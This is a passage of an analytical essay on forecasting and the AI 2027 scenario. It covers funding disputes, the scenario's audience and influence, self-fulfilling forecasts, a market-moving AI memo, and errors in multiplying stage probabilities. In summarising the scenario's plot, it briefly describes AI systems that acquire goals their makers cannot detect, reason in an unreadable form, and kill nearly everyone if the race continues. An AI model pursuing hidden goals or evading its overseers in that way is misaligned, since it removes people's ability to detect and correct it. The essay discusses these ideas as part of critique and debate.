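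Rosenberg's best public example concerns Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. FRI had run a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity's survival. They predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the results suggested that progress on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving then invited proposals for better benchmarks. Its call cites the tournament, and Rosenberg said FRI had been told that the tournament played a part in it. The connection is plausible, but outsiders can check only the citation.

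The other public evidence is that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, several RAND reports and major newspapers cite FRI. But people can find work worth citing without choosing differently because of it. One commenter pressed this point and added that Rosenberg had assumed the influence was good.

Another commenter thought that superforecasters in FRI's tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI ludicrously low, and worried that FRI's advice might therefore have weakened companies' policies. The reply was that FRI's work for companies had so far mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tended to agree.

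Rosenberg conceded that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks, since they often underestimated progress, and that he was uncertain whether the field would achieve enough in future. He asked people to compare FRI with think tanks and with data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it lowers the standard of proof for all of them, and he admitted that most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him.

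Marcus is right that outsiders have seen few results from the funding. His conclusion is harder to establish, because confidential advice would leave little public evidence even if it worked well. A participant in the follow-up discussion *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* asked what results would justify the funding. Neither Marcus's post nor Rosenberg's reply gives a figure, so the two sides can still disagree about whether a new example is enough.

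The dispute applies only partly to detailed scenarios. Marcus was mainly attacking the kind of forecasting associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which many people each spend a little time estimating the probability of a well-defined event. He also posted *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on LessWrong, where an *AI 2027* author, evidently Lifland, largely agreed with him about that kind and said this was why he had changed what he worked on. The *AI 2027* author was more excited about work like that scenario, which involves long thought and gets most of its value from new frameworks rather than the numbers. Marcus answered that his doubts did extend to *AI 2027*, because its predictions were too aggressive and would make AI safety people look silly. That objection is about credibility, which a scenario could damage however little effort it took to write.

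Rosenberg criticised his own field, forecasting, for often lacking detailed reports that explain the reasoning behind forecasts. He thought forecasts were at their best alongside such reports, ideally by several experts who disagree. An official can do little planning with a probability alone, and a detailed scenario supplies an explanation, though usually from one team with one view.

### Readers reached and decisions changed

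*AI 2027* had an unusually large audience for policy writing. A few weeks after publication, its team reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had also given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then made a film about the scenario for about $50,000 and 450 hours of staff time. It had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the film, its first long one, and got far more. Including staff time, the film cost about 11 cents for each hour people spent watching or otherwise engaging with it. These figures come from organisations that wanted a large audience, but they are consistent with one another, and there is little reason to doubt that the scenario reached far more people than a policy paper normally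 does.

*AI 2027* also reached people with influence over policy, including Vice-President Vance, who read it and discussed it with the columnist Ross Douthat. When the conversation turned to a pause in AI development, Vance didn't rule one out, but he worried about China. A defender of *AI 2027* considered this an excellent result for a single piece of writing. American officials had been talking about beating China for years before it appeared, so it was surprising that a vice-president would discuss slowing down at all.

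But the conversation doesn't show that Vance did anything differently. One sympathetic reader called his interest an impressive feat, but argued that the team needed officials to change their priorities, and that reading a scenario falls far short of that.

There is much less evidence that scenarios have changed people's decisions. Rosenberg wrote that forecasts of AI timelines and risk had greatly affected people's careers, and he mentioned the popular videos based on *AI 2027*. That is plausible, since 80,000 Hours uses such forecasts in its career advice. But he didn't say how many people had changed jobs, and someone who moved into AI safety in 2025 may have had several reasons.

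In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht thought that the best-known predictions had hardly affected even the policy organisations closest to the people who made them. He was writing only a month after *AI 2027* came out, which is too soon to judge its influence. But he also included *Situational Awareness*, another widely read prediction, which had been out since the previous summer.

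Leicht supported his view with the record of safety advocates in 2023 and 2024, who he thought could have foreseen three problems. In his account, growing commercial use turned governments away from safety, which undermined the international safety summits. He also thought that the advocates' close ties to one political party put their gains at risk when power changed hands, and that this led to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Finally, he argued that rules based on the amount of computing power used in training became less precise as the technology changed, which contributed to the governor's veto of the California bill SB-1047.

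Such things are easier to see afterwards, and Leicht didn't show that any forecast contained them at the time. His explanation for the failures is still useful. He says that some people make predictions and others draft and promote policies, but almost nobody does the work in between of using predictions to decide which allies to seek, which proposals to prepare and when to bring them forward.

He thought this work matters more in AI than in most fields because opportunities to change policy are short. One might open when AI is first badly misused, or when it first visibly puts many people out of work, and an organisation that starts preparing then will be too late. He wanted each organisation to bet on one specific course of events. A group that expected job losses first would build ties with unions early and have measures ready for displaced workers. Most of these bets would fail, but he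 hoped that together they would cover enough possibilities.

Leicht's argument supports part of the opportunity-cost case, because it suggests that further effort should go to using existing predictions. But it doesn't suggest that making those predictions was a waste, since organisations need a picture of the future before they can bet on it.

### Would the writers otherwise be in Washington?

Scenario writing takes effort from advocacy only if the same people or money would otherwise go to advocacy. One count, based on organisations' public websites, found fewer than 60 full-time AI governance advocates in the United States, and about three researchers for every advocate. If the three people who spent most of their time on *AI 2027* had all become advocates instead, they would have increased that number by at least 5%, a meaningful addition to such a small field.

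But writing scenarios and contacting policymakers take different skills. Volunteers quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Our current big stupid* said they work to get one reply from a policymaker, then answer each further reply until they get a meeting. After that they stay in touch, keep sending information and suggest specific actions, such as tabling a motion or voting a certain way. Larsen could clearly have done this, because he had founded an advocacy organisation. It's less obvious that managing correspondence with congressional offices was the next best use of time for Alexander, a blogger, or Lifland, a forecaster.

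Much of the time people spend on forecasting platforms has an even lower opportunity cost. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* said they had been somewhat addicted to two of them, but thought the platforms had plausibly replaced something worse, such as social media. Thousands of person-years spent this way would mostly have been leisure otherwise. By contrast, an organiser of an annual survey of AI forecasts logged 18 working hours on the 2026 edition, plus an estimated 20 to 60 by helpers. Hundreds of people take part each year, and the organiser still called the decision to run it again borderline. Scenario writers could usefully publish a similar log of their months of work.

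The opportunity-cost argument is stronger against a large grant than against a forecaster who decides to write a story, because money is easier to redirect than people. A foundation can pay for either a forecasting platform or six advocates without anyone having to learn a new job. One commenter on Marcus's post argued that AI forecasting should have to compete with everything else in the AI safety budget, which would be a harder test than it had faced so far. Rosenberg accepted the comparison.

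The other common reply is that a famous scenario gets its writers meetings that an unknown advocate couldn't get. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that between 100 and 1,000 people will determine how much political will there is, and that their beliefs need to change before any good plan can be used. If that is right, who visited a scenario's website matters more than whether it had a million visitors. Three advocates who each met ten different members of that group a month could see all 1,000 in under three years, but only if those people agreed to meet them. If a vice-president has already read the scenario, he, or at least his staff, is presumably easier to approach.

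Access to officials helps only those who have something specific to ask for. The sympathetic reader who warned against overrating Vance's interest recommended that the team follow *AI 2027* with many one-to-one meetings and draft specific bills or executive orders. Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, the team published *AI 2040*, which at least sets out what the team wants from officials.

The second scenario, *AI 2040*, also weakens the critics' original contrast between forecasting and planning. Participants in *Our current big stupid* complained that hardly anyone was working out policies for a world much more concerned about AI, because the field concentrated on what politicians already find acceptable. *AI 2040* works out such a policy as a detailed scenario. A critic who wants plans for a sudden shift in political will should count at least some of those months as the work they were asking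 for.

That defence doesn't cover every new scenario. Another story about the same race, with new dates but no proposed action for officials, would add little to the reach of the first. The months spent writing it would probably be better spent using the existing scenarios to draft laws and meet officials. The evidence for this is weak, because the advocates haven't published figures on how often a meeting changes a decision either. Both groups could start by recording how each official first heard of them and what that official later did.

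## Does publishing a scenario make people act less, or act worse?

Showing officials a scenario helps only if they respond well, and some critics expect readers to respond badly. Ordinary readers might give up because the outcome looks settled, while companies and governments might race harder to build AI. If the predicted events don't happen by the year in the title, people might ignore the next warning. These objections would apply even if the scenario took very little time to write.

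### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it causes the event, and self-defeating if publishing it prevents the event. Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's shops will run out of flour. People rush to buy some and empty the shelves, although the shops had enough for an ordinary week. But if a radio station forecasts a traffic jam at five o'clock, enough drivers may leave early to keep the road clear.

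A forecast that comes true isn't necessarily self-fulfilling, because the event might have happened anyway. There are four possibilities:

| | It would have happened without the forecast | It would not have happened without the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | The forecast was right and made no difference | The forecast was self-fulfilling |
| It doesn't happen | The forecast was self-defeating | The forecast was wrong and made no difference |

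People can see which row they are in, but to find the column they need to know what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. They can investigate this one step at a time: who read the forecast, whether it changed their beliefs, whether they then acted differently, and whether that affected the outcome.

Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with the AI researcher Saffron Huang, includes an example of each effect. In venture capital, excitement about a company brings in money, which helps it win its market. In the other example, some people say Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 American election partly because forecasts favoured her so strongly that her supporters stayed at home. Huang's interviewer admitted that this explanation came after the fact and that nobody volunteers it as their reason for staying home. But the effect wouldn't have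 to be large to change a close result. If 52 of every 100 people who plan to vote support the favourite, and 8% of her supporters stay at home because she seems certain to win, she gets about 47.8 votes to her rival's 48.

Whether publishing a forecast makes it more or less likely to come true depends on what people naturally do when they believe it. A footnote in *AI 2027* denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses the hope that the events won't happen. That is good evidence of the team's intent, but the same story could lead a voter to write to Congress and a company to hire faster.

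### Does the story hide the choices?

Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, posted her criticism soon after *AI 2027* came out. She thought the scenario taught people to see the future as something that happens to them rather than something they construct. Because the team advertised its forecasting credentials and told a story in which each event led neatly to the next, she expected readers who hadn't thought much about AI to conclude that the outcome was more or less inevitable. *Hyperstition*, an essay on whether such predictions are self-fulfilling, quotes her complaint that the team was "burying leverage points for action", the points where somebody could have changed the course of events.

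The scenario has one obvious leverage point, the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Huang found even that bleak, because two people decide whether the vote goes 6–4 one way or the other, and no reader is likely to be one of them. Elsewhere, she thought, things just happen. For example, businesses replace their staff as soon as AI is good enough, although in reality managers would have to decide to do it. Unlike players in the team's war games, who saw the results of their own choices, readers see only the path the writers picked.

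She also objected to how the team handled uncertainty. It drew one line on a graph and said the margin of error was very wide. She asked why the team would fix readers' attention on that line if the margin covers most of the graph.

Kokotajlo replied to her online. She told Reboot that he agreed the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. He said the team would later publish a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also said there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people to pull strings.

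Huang thought this made sense, but she also thought he probably underrated his influence. She asked why the team hadn't waited until the recommendations were ready and published everything together. As a smaller step, her interviewer suggested marking each turning point in the story and naming the government or company action that would have changed it.

The full recommendations arrived fifteen months later, in *AI 2040*. If the team had held *AI 2027* back until then, more than a year of its events would already have been in the past, too late for anyone to prepare for them. But marking the turning points would have taken little extra work, since the team had already worked out the causes of each event to write the story. Kokotajlo's modesty about influence is also hard to reconcile with his hope for a broad public conversation, which requires a lot of influence.

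There is little evidence that the story made people passive. Huang mentioned a friend in AI safety who found it depressing and felt discouraged, and she said she had learned nothing from it about what to do. She also doubted that ordinary readers would believe the story, because the endings read like science fiction. If she is right, they won't conclude that the outcome is inevitable. Passivity is a danger mainly for readers who believe the story and see no role for themselves in it.

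Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly giving some people the story, others the same story with its turning points marked, and others a plain summary of the argument. They would then ask everyone how much they think people can still change the outcome, and check a month later who had acted, for example by contacting a representative. If readers of the unmarked story did less than the others, Huang would have a strong case. If they felt gloomier but did just as much, the gloom would matter less.

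### Does it speed up the race?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, worried instead that some readers would do too much. Although he thought the full story had practically no chance of coming true, he welcomed the attempt to frighten people into acting, because the United States had passed almost no laws on the risks of AI. But he worried about the scenario's effect on companies and governments.

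He argued that AI companies want investors to believe AGI is close because this helps them raise enormous sums. When outsiders with no product to sell write that it's close, they give the companies free marketing and distract people from the flaws in the companies' own claims. Because the plot depends heavily on conflict between the United States and China, it also gives hawks in both countries a reason to hand more money and power to the fastest-moving companies. He expected governments to focus on short-term measures such as export controls, which he thinks China will overcome, and to neglect research into safer kinds of AI. He would have preferred a story about a large international research project on AI safety, which he had proposed in 2017.

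Some features of the plot support him. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that Chinese AI has the wrong goals in both endings and only American AI can turn out safe, so a reader can easily treat making AI safe and beating China as the same goal. The slowdown ending is also very favorable to OpenBrain, since the government gives the company its competitors' computing power.

A defender on the forum replied that the story's moral is nearly the reverse. China doesn't slow down in either ending. People survive if the Americans slow down, but if the Americans race, their own AI kills nearly everyone. This is a fair reading of the plot, but people who hear about the scenario second-hand may learn only that there is a race and that China is close behind.

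Marcus doesn't name any investor who put in money, or any official who asked for a larger budget, because of the story. An investment memo or budget request that relied on the scenario would be good evidence for his argument, as would a jump in spending that earlier plans can't explain. Without such evidence, it's hard to separate the scenario's effect from that of a race already under way. On 11 February 2025, seven weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, Fortune (2025) described the two countries as being in an AI arms race.

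People still say that some scenarios help to bring the race about. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast on relations between the two countries, list *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as examples.

Huang and Marcus could both be right about different readers. Among people who believe the story, members of the public may feel helpless, while ministers and investors may feel rushed. That would be the worst combination, because the people with the least to gain from a race would drop out of the debate.

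### What Vance said

Both sides have used Vice-President Vance as evidence. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, released on 21 May, where AI was one topic among many. Six days earlier, Douthat had published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vance said he hadn't listened to that conversation but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

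Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't.

One LessWrong participant concluded that the scenario had failed completely, because Vance saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. The participant argued that if officials have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will always choose beating China. A defender of the scenario disagreed and called the interview an excellent result.

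Knowing what Vance would have said if he had never read *AI 2027* would help us judge between them. His worry about China is very weak evidence, because a senior member of his administration would probably have raised it anyway. His "I don't know" is slightly more informative, since a politician who had never thought about losing control of AI might well have dismissed the idea of a pause. That favours the defenders only a little, partly because Douthat had raised the idea in his question.

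Vance's answer also leaves out the story's slowdown ending, which covers almost exactly the case he was worried about. America slows down, China doesn't, and America still comes out ahead. It's unclear from the interview whether he found that ending unconvincing or remembered the threat better than how the story resolved it.

It also doesn't show what Vance thinks in private. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* interpreted his other answers on AI as a pitch to people in the technology industry who fear that worried voters will bring regulation. When Douthat asked him about people feeling obsolete, Vance said there were more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Slow Boring pointed out that the number of tellers had peaked in 2007 and then fallen by about half. A politician who wants to reassure the technology industry has a reason to sound doubtful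 about a pause, whatever he believes.

His later remarks don't show a clear change either. In 2026, The Dialog quoted him discussing Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, and he talked about winning the AI race against every other country and balancing safety against innovation. Better evidence would be a statement about pausing that he made before April 2025, or a record of him or his staff using the scenario to make a decision.

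### A story that moved share prices

Investors have reacted to an AI scenario more visibly than any official has. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI takes over white-collar work. Companies lay off workers and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%.

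The next day the Dow Jones share index fell more than 800 points. James DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the memo the main reason, and noted that its authors had clearly said it wasn't a prediction. News agencies also linked the memo to the fall, but more cautiously. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reported that the memo had unsettled global markets, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

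The memo was only partly responsible for the fall in share prices. According to TheStreet Pro, the financial media spent most of that Monday blaming a dispute over President Trump's tariffs, although its own columnist thought fear of AI had done more of the damage. Reuters also reported that American software shares were already down 24% for the year, and similar essays had been circulating among investors that month. To estimate the memo's effect, an economist could compare the companies it named with similar companies it didn't name. If shares in the named companies fell further that day, tariffs would be unlikely to explain the difference.

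So a scenario can affect what people do within a day, even when its writers say they aren't predicting anything. But investors are an unusual audience, because a trader who thinks the story is nonsense may still sell if she expects other people to believe it and wants to sell before they do. A voter or an official gains nothing by acting on a story just because other people might believe it.

The fall in share prices on one Monday also can't show whether the memo was self-fulfilling or self-defeating. It would be self-fulfilling if the selling made the layoffs more likely, perhaps because software companies found it harder to raise money and cut staff to save cash. But the memo could also lead banks to lend more carefully to the people and companies it described as vulnerable, which could make it self-defeating.

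Within days, critics gave frightened readers a detailed counterargument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities that cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over the previous year. The report also argued that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would naturally limit the spiral. *AI 2027* drew plenty of objections too, but readers couldn't check most of its story against recent job figures because it was about 2027.

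### The year in the title

In the funding dispute, the forecaster Marcus had feared that *AI 2027* would make AI safety people look silly, and the year in the title increased that risk. A veteran of the AI safety debate, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, wrote on LessWrong that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, to the detriment of more cooperative people. The harm to others is the more serious part of this complaint. The team gets the attention, but if the public later decides that the warnings were hype, everyone who warns about AI will suffer, including people who never named a year.

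Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had complained before the launch. The critic had kept quiet because he expected to be ignored, and he accepted that this was possibly a mistake.

Kokotajlo says the team held a survey to choose the name. He ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, because he saw the project as the promised ending to *What 2026 looks like*, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He had liked the third title earlier, but discussions before the survey persuaded him that the name should be short and include the number 27. In hindsight, he thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the title they used, and he used it as an unofficial subtitle on LessWrong.

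The alternative title had problems too. The web address the team proposed for it also contained the year, and another participant in the discussion pointed out that the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like. One defender of the published title doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another argued that people who really believe superintelligence may be that close should say so loudly, so that others can take it seriously now and correct them later if they are wrong.

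One researcher thought the dates in AI 2027 were too early but didn't worry much about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody thinks of it as a normal technology any more, people will forgive the year, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. He is probably right about people who follow AI closely, but the argument is less convincing for someone who has only heard the title and will judge it by whether the world looks different on 1 January 2028.

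The team could have foreseen this problem. If the story was an 80th-percentile fast scenario, as Alexander suggested, there was roughly an 80% chance that its events would not be finished by the end of 2027. A forecaster who correctly gives a 20% chance of a flood this year will still look wrong to the neighbours four times out of five.

Superintelligence could also fail to arrive in 2027 because the warning worked. If the scenario alarmed governments into slowing AI companies down, many people would remember only that the date in its title was wrong.

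## How probable can a detailed scenario be?

A detailed scenario can be wrong about more than its date. *AI 2027* also contains a theft, a leak, a committee vote and a long series of technical advances, and the story comes true as written only if all of them happen. By the conjunction rule, the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of the less likely one. If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the chance that it rains and the trains run late can't be above 30%, because every day with both is also a day with rain. This holds whether or not rain delays trains.

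To find out how far below 30% the answer lies, we need the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A) is the probability of B in the cases where A happens. If it rains on 30% of days and the trains run late on half of those days, the chance of rain and late trains is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the trains run late on 20% of all days, someone who multiplies 0.3 by 0.2 gets 6%, which is much too low because the trains are late more often when it rains. Each further claim in a story adds another factor, which has to be the probability of that claim given all the earlier ones.

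### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In his critique of *AI 2027*, Gary Marcus multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to its darker ending. The steps he called longshots included reliable AI, AI that reasons in a form people can't read, a specific set of political choices, machines with specific motives, and humans who don't fight back. Marcus assumed eight such steps, each with a 5% chance, which he thought was generous. He also assumed they were independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

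The multiplication is correct, but the answer changes enormously with the number he put in:

| Chance of each of eight independent steps | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 20% | About 1 in 390,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

Giving each of the eight steps a probability of 50% instead of 5% makes the story 100 million times more probable. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 5%, but Marcus didn't list all the steps or argue for that figure step by step. He did give reasons to expect delays. In 2012 people heard that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but when he wrote in 2025, such cars ran in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. In 2023 people heard that AI would stop making things up within months.

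These are good reasons to doubt that an advance will arrive on the story's schedule, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will ever arrive. Marcus himself wrote that he couldn't promise AGI wouldn't come within ten years. A step could easily have a 5% chance of happening by its date in the story and a 60% chance of happening eventually.

Independence matters just as much. If each of the eight steps has a 5% chance, the conjunction rule allows the probability of all eight to be anywhere from zero to 5%. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 1.25% chance, independently of the others in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 5% chance, as Marcus supposed. But if research is easy to automate, all eight steps happen 66% of the time, so the whole story has a probability of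 about 2.7%, or 1 in 38, compared with Marcus's 1 in 26 billion.

Many of the steps in *AI 2027* have a common cause like this, since each AI system helps to build the next. Other steps make each other less likely. For example, the more plainly an AI system misbehaves, the less likely its makers are to keep using it. Correcting for dependence almost certainly raises the estimated probability of the technical steps all happening, but it can lower the estimate for other steps.

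Marcus also assumed that every step must happen for the story to come true. That's right for the story as written, which ends with tame, human-like creatures living among data centres, but people could lose control of AI without that ending. Some steps can also happen in more than one way. If a step can happen in any of three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, it has a 49% chance of happening.

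Marcus's argument was stronger when he used the team's own forecasts. He pointed out that only one of the three forecasts on the team's graph gave a superhuman coder even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. The story's dates depend on that coder. By the conjunction rule, anyone who gives the coder a 30% chance of arriving by then has to give the story, with its dates, less than 30%. Marcus also thought the team should have estimated a probability for each longshot. That was a fair request, because readers could then have seen which steps the team found doubtful.

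### Trump's six stages

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on a reference site about reasoning and AI, describes how the statistician Nate Silver had used the same method in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, and multiplying the six chances gives about 2%.

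By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%. He won the nomination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number. This method can make almost any event look improbable, including events that later happen. He considers it "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

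Arbital attributes this to several mistakes. People use each stage's initial probability instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be more than one route, or that a stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, because very high ones feel overconfident. Yet the market's 75% implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages.

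Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since one in fifty events with that probability should happen. The 25% is better evidence, because it was so far from what people were willing to bet at the time. Silver later criticised his own forecast for lacking a real statistical model, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, largely agreed. Silver also thought that he should have started at 10–12%. Six stages at 70% each would have given him 12%, so underestimating each stage by 20 percentage points was enough to make his answer six times too small.

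Imagining that the earlier stages have happened is harder than it sounds, because people change their minds too little even after a real surprise, and presumably even less after an imagined one. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised Philip Tetlock's political experts, the "foxes", who drew on many different ideas, changed their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory required. The "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, changed theirs 19% as much as required.

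Marcus's calculation shows the problem. Suppose seven of his eight steps have happened. On his figures, the odds against that were more than a billion to one. Hardly anyone in that world would still give the last step a 5% chance. People would conclude that they had badly misunderstood AI and would expect the eighth step to follow.

### When multiplying is right

Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether goes too far, because the chain rule is true and people can use it well. The blogger jefftk defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of jefftk's calculations an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The calculation estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen when they die are later revived.

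He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also looked for other routes, but thought the main alternative had less than a 0.1% chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

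He admitted that his first version mistakenly included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it's hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to trust the result less.

jefftk pointed out that businesses multiply stages all the time. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement, 2% of them click on it, and 5% of those who click buy something. The company can expect ten sales. Such estimates aren't perfect, but in his view they are much better than guessing the share of buyers directly. They work because the company has counted how many people at each stage went on to the next, so the 5% already applies only to people who clicked.

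Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is right when the outcome requires every step and each number is the chance of passing that step after passing the earlier ones. The result is most reliable when the numbers come from counting past cases. Nobody has counted how often companies with a superhuman coder go on to build a superhuman researcher, so a product of eight guesses about AI is unreliable. Writing out the steps is still useful, because two people can find the step they disagree about, and because the whole scenario can't be more probable than its least probable step.

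People can also use the opposite trick to make a danger look likely, by listing separate routes to the same disaster instead of stages that all have to happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one of them happens. A large probability built from many small guesses deserves as much suspicion as a tiny one reached by multiplying the chances of many stages.

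### Comparing stories at equal detail

Even if all the numbers are right, a long enough story has a tiny probability, whether it is dull or exciting. If you toss a coin twenty times and write down the results in order, the sequence you get had a 1 in 1,048,576 chance. Twenty heads in a row would have been exactly as likely. But "between 8 and 12 heads" has a 74% chance, because it covers 772,616 different sequences.

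"AI carries on much as it has" sounds probable because it covers a huge number of different futures, just as "between 8 and 12 heads" covers many sequences of coin flips. A version as detailed as *AI 2027* would have to name the leading company and the size of its lead, describe the next four models, and explain what Washington and Beijing did each month. If it made 50 claims, each with a 90% chance of being right given the earlier ones, it would have about a 0.5% chance of being entirely right, but that wouldn't be evidence that dramatic change is coming.

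The exact story in *AI 2027* is very improbable, but that's no reason to prefer another story. We have to compare two full stories or two broad claims. If *AI 2027* has a probability of 1 in 10 million and an equally detailed story in which progress stalls has a probability of 1 in a million, the second is ten times as probable. That ratio is informative even though both numbers are tiny. Kokotajlo's test for his 2021 post was a comparison of this kind.

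Taylor Lunt's list may well turn out to be right, but it consists mostly of denials and is less detailed than the scenario. If each of his six main predictions has an 85% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 38%. That is far higher than anyone would give the scenario, mostly because a denial rules out so little. For example, "Chinese spies will not have stolen a model" is compatible with a slump, a boom, a treaty or a war.

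Equally detailed stories can still differ in probability. Marcus could accept the last few paragraphs and still say that a stall is a thousand times more probable than the team's scenario. He would have to defend that ratio, and he couldn't do it by counting the steps in only one of the stories.

### What the core claims leave

For most purposes it's easier to drop the incidental detail from both stories and compare their core claims. A fairly sceptical reader of *AI 2027* might give a 40% chance to its first core claim, that AI greatly speeds up AI research. If that claim is true, she might give a 30% chance to the second, that the systems acquire goals their makers can't detect. If both are true, she might give a 40% chance to the third, that the people in charge press on. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%.

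She can then put back what she took out. She gives events a 20% chance of moving as fast as they do in the story, which is roughly Alexander's estimate. Given all that, she allows a 10% chance for the theft of a model in February 2027, 2% for the leak to the *New York Times* in October, and 5% for a 6–4 vote:

| What she is judging | Probability |
|---|---|
| The three core claims, at any date | 4.8% |
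| The core claims on the story's schedule | About 1% |
| The same, with the theft, the leak and the vote as written | About 1 in a million |

These inputs are invented, but others would give a similar pattern. Adding the theft, leak and vote makes the full story 10,000 times less probable but doesn't change the 4.8% probability of the core claims. A reader who dismisses the danger because the full story is a one-in-a-million event has used the wrong row. A more worried reader might give the core claims 80%, 60% and 70%, which multiply to 34%. The two readers' estimates differ by a factor of seven, and learning more about newspapers or committee votes wouldn't narrow that gap.

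The middle row is the right one for decisions that fall before the end of 2027. A writer can also abuse the distinction between core claims and incidental details by calling every doubtful part incidental. Readers can test whether a part is incidental by deleting it and checking whether the ending still follows. The leak is clearly incidental, since the committee could have learned about Agent-4 in some other way. The opaque reasoning is harder to classify, as the team acknowledged.

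Dropping detail also makes a claim less informative, even as it makes it more likely to be true. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with inflation forecasts in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). "Between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although the wider range is more likely to contain the answer. They suggested measuring a statement's value by how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. By that standard, a full scenario is a poor forecast because it is so improbable, and so is "AI may be dangerous", because it tells people almost nothing. The scenario's core claims, with a rough range of dates, are more probable than the full scenario and more informative than the general warning.

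### Why the likeliest path runs early

A scenario in which nothing unexpected goes wrong usually reaches its ending too soon. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay giving its author's view and not the institute's, explains that even careful writers make this mistake when they repeatedly choose the most plausible next step. They leave out unexpected delays, like a builder whose schedule assumes every delivery will arrive on time. Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy.

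Suppose a project has ten steps. Each takes one month if all goes well, but has a 30% chance of a problem that adds three months. A writer who picks the more likely outcome at every step will have the project finish in ten months. That is the most probable single path, but its probability is only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Three delays are typical, and they can fall on any three of the ten steps, so the median finishing time is 19 months.

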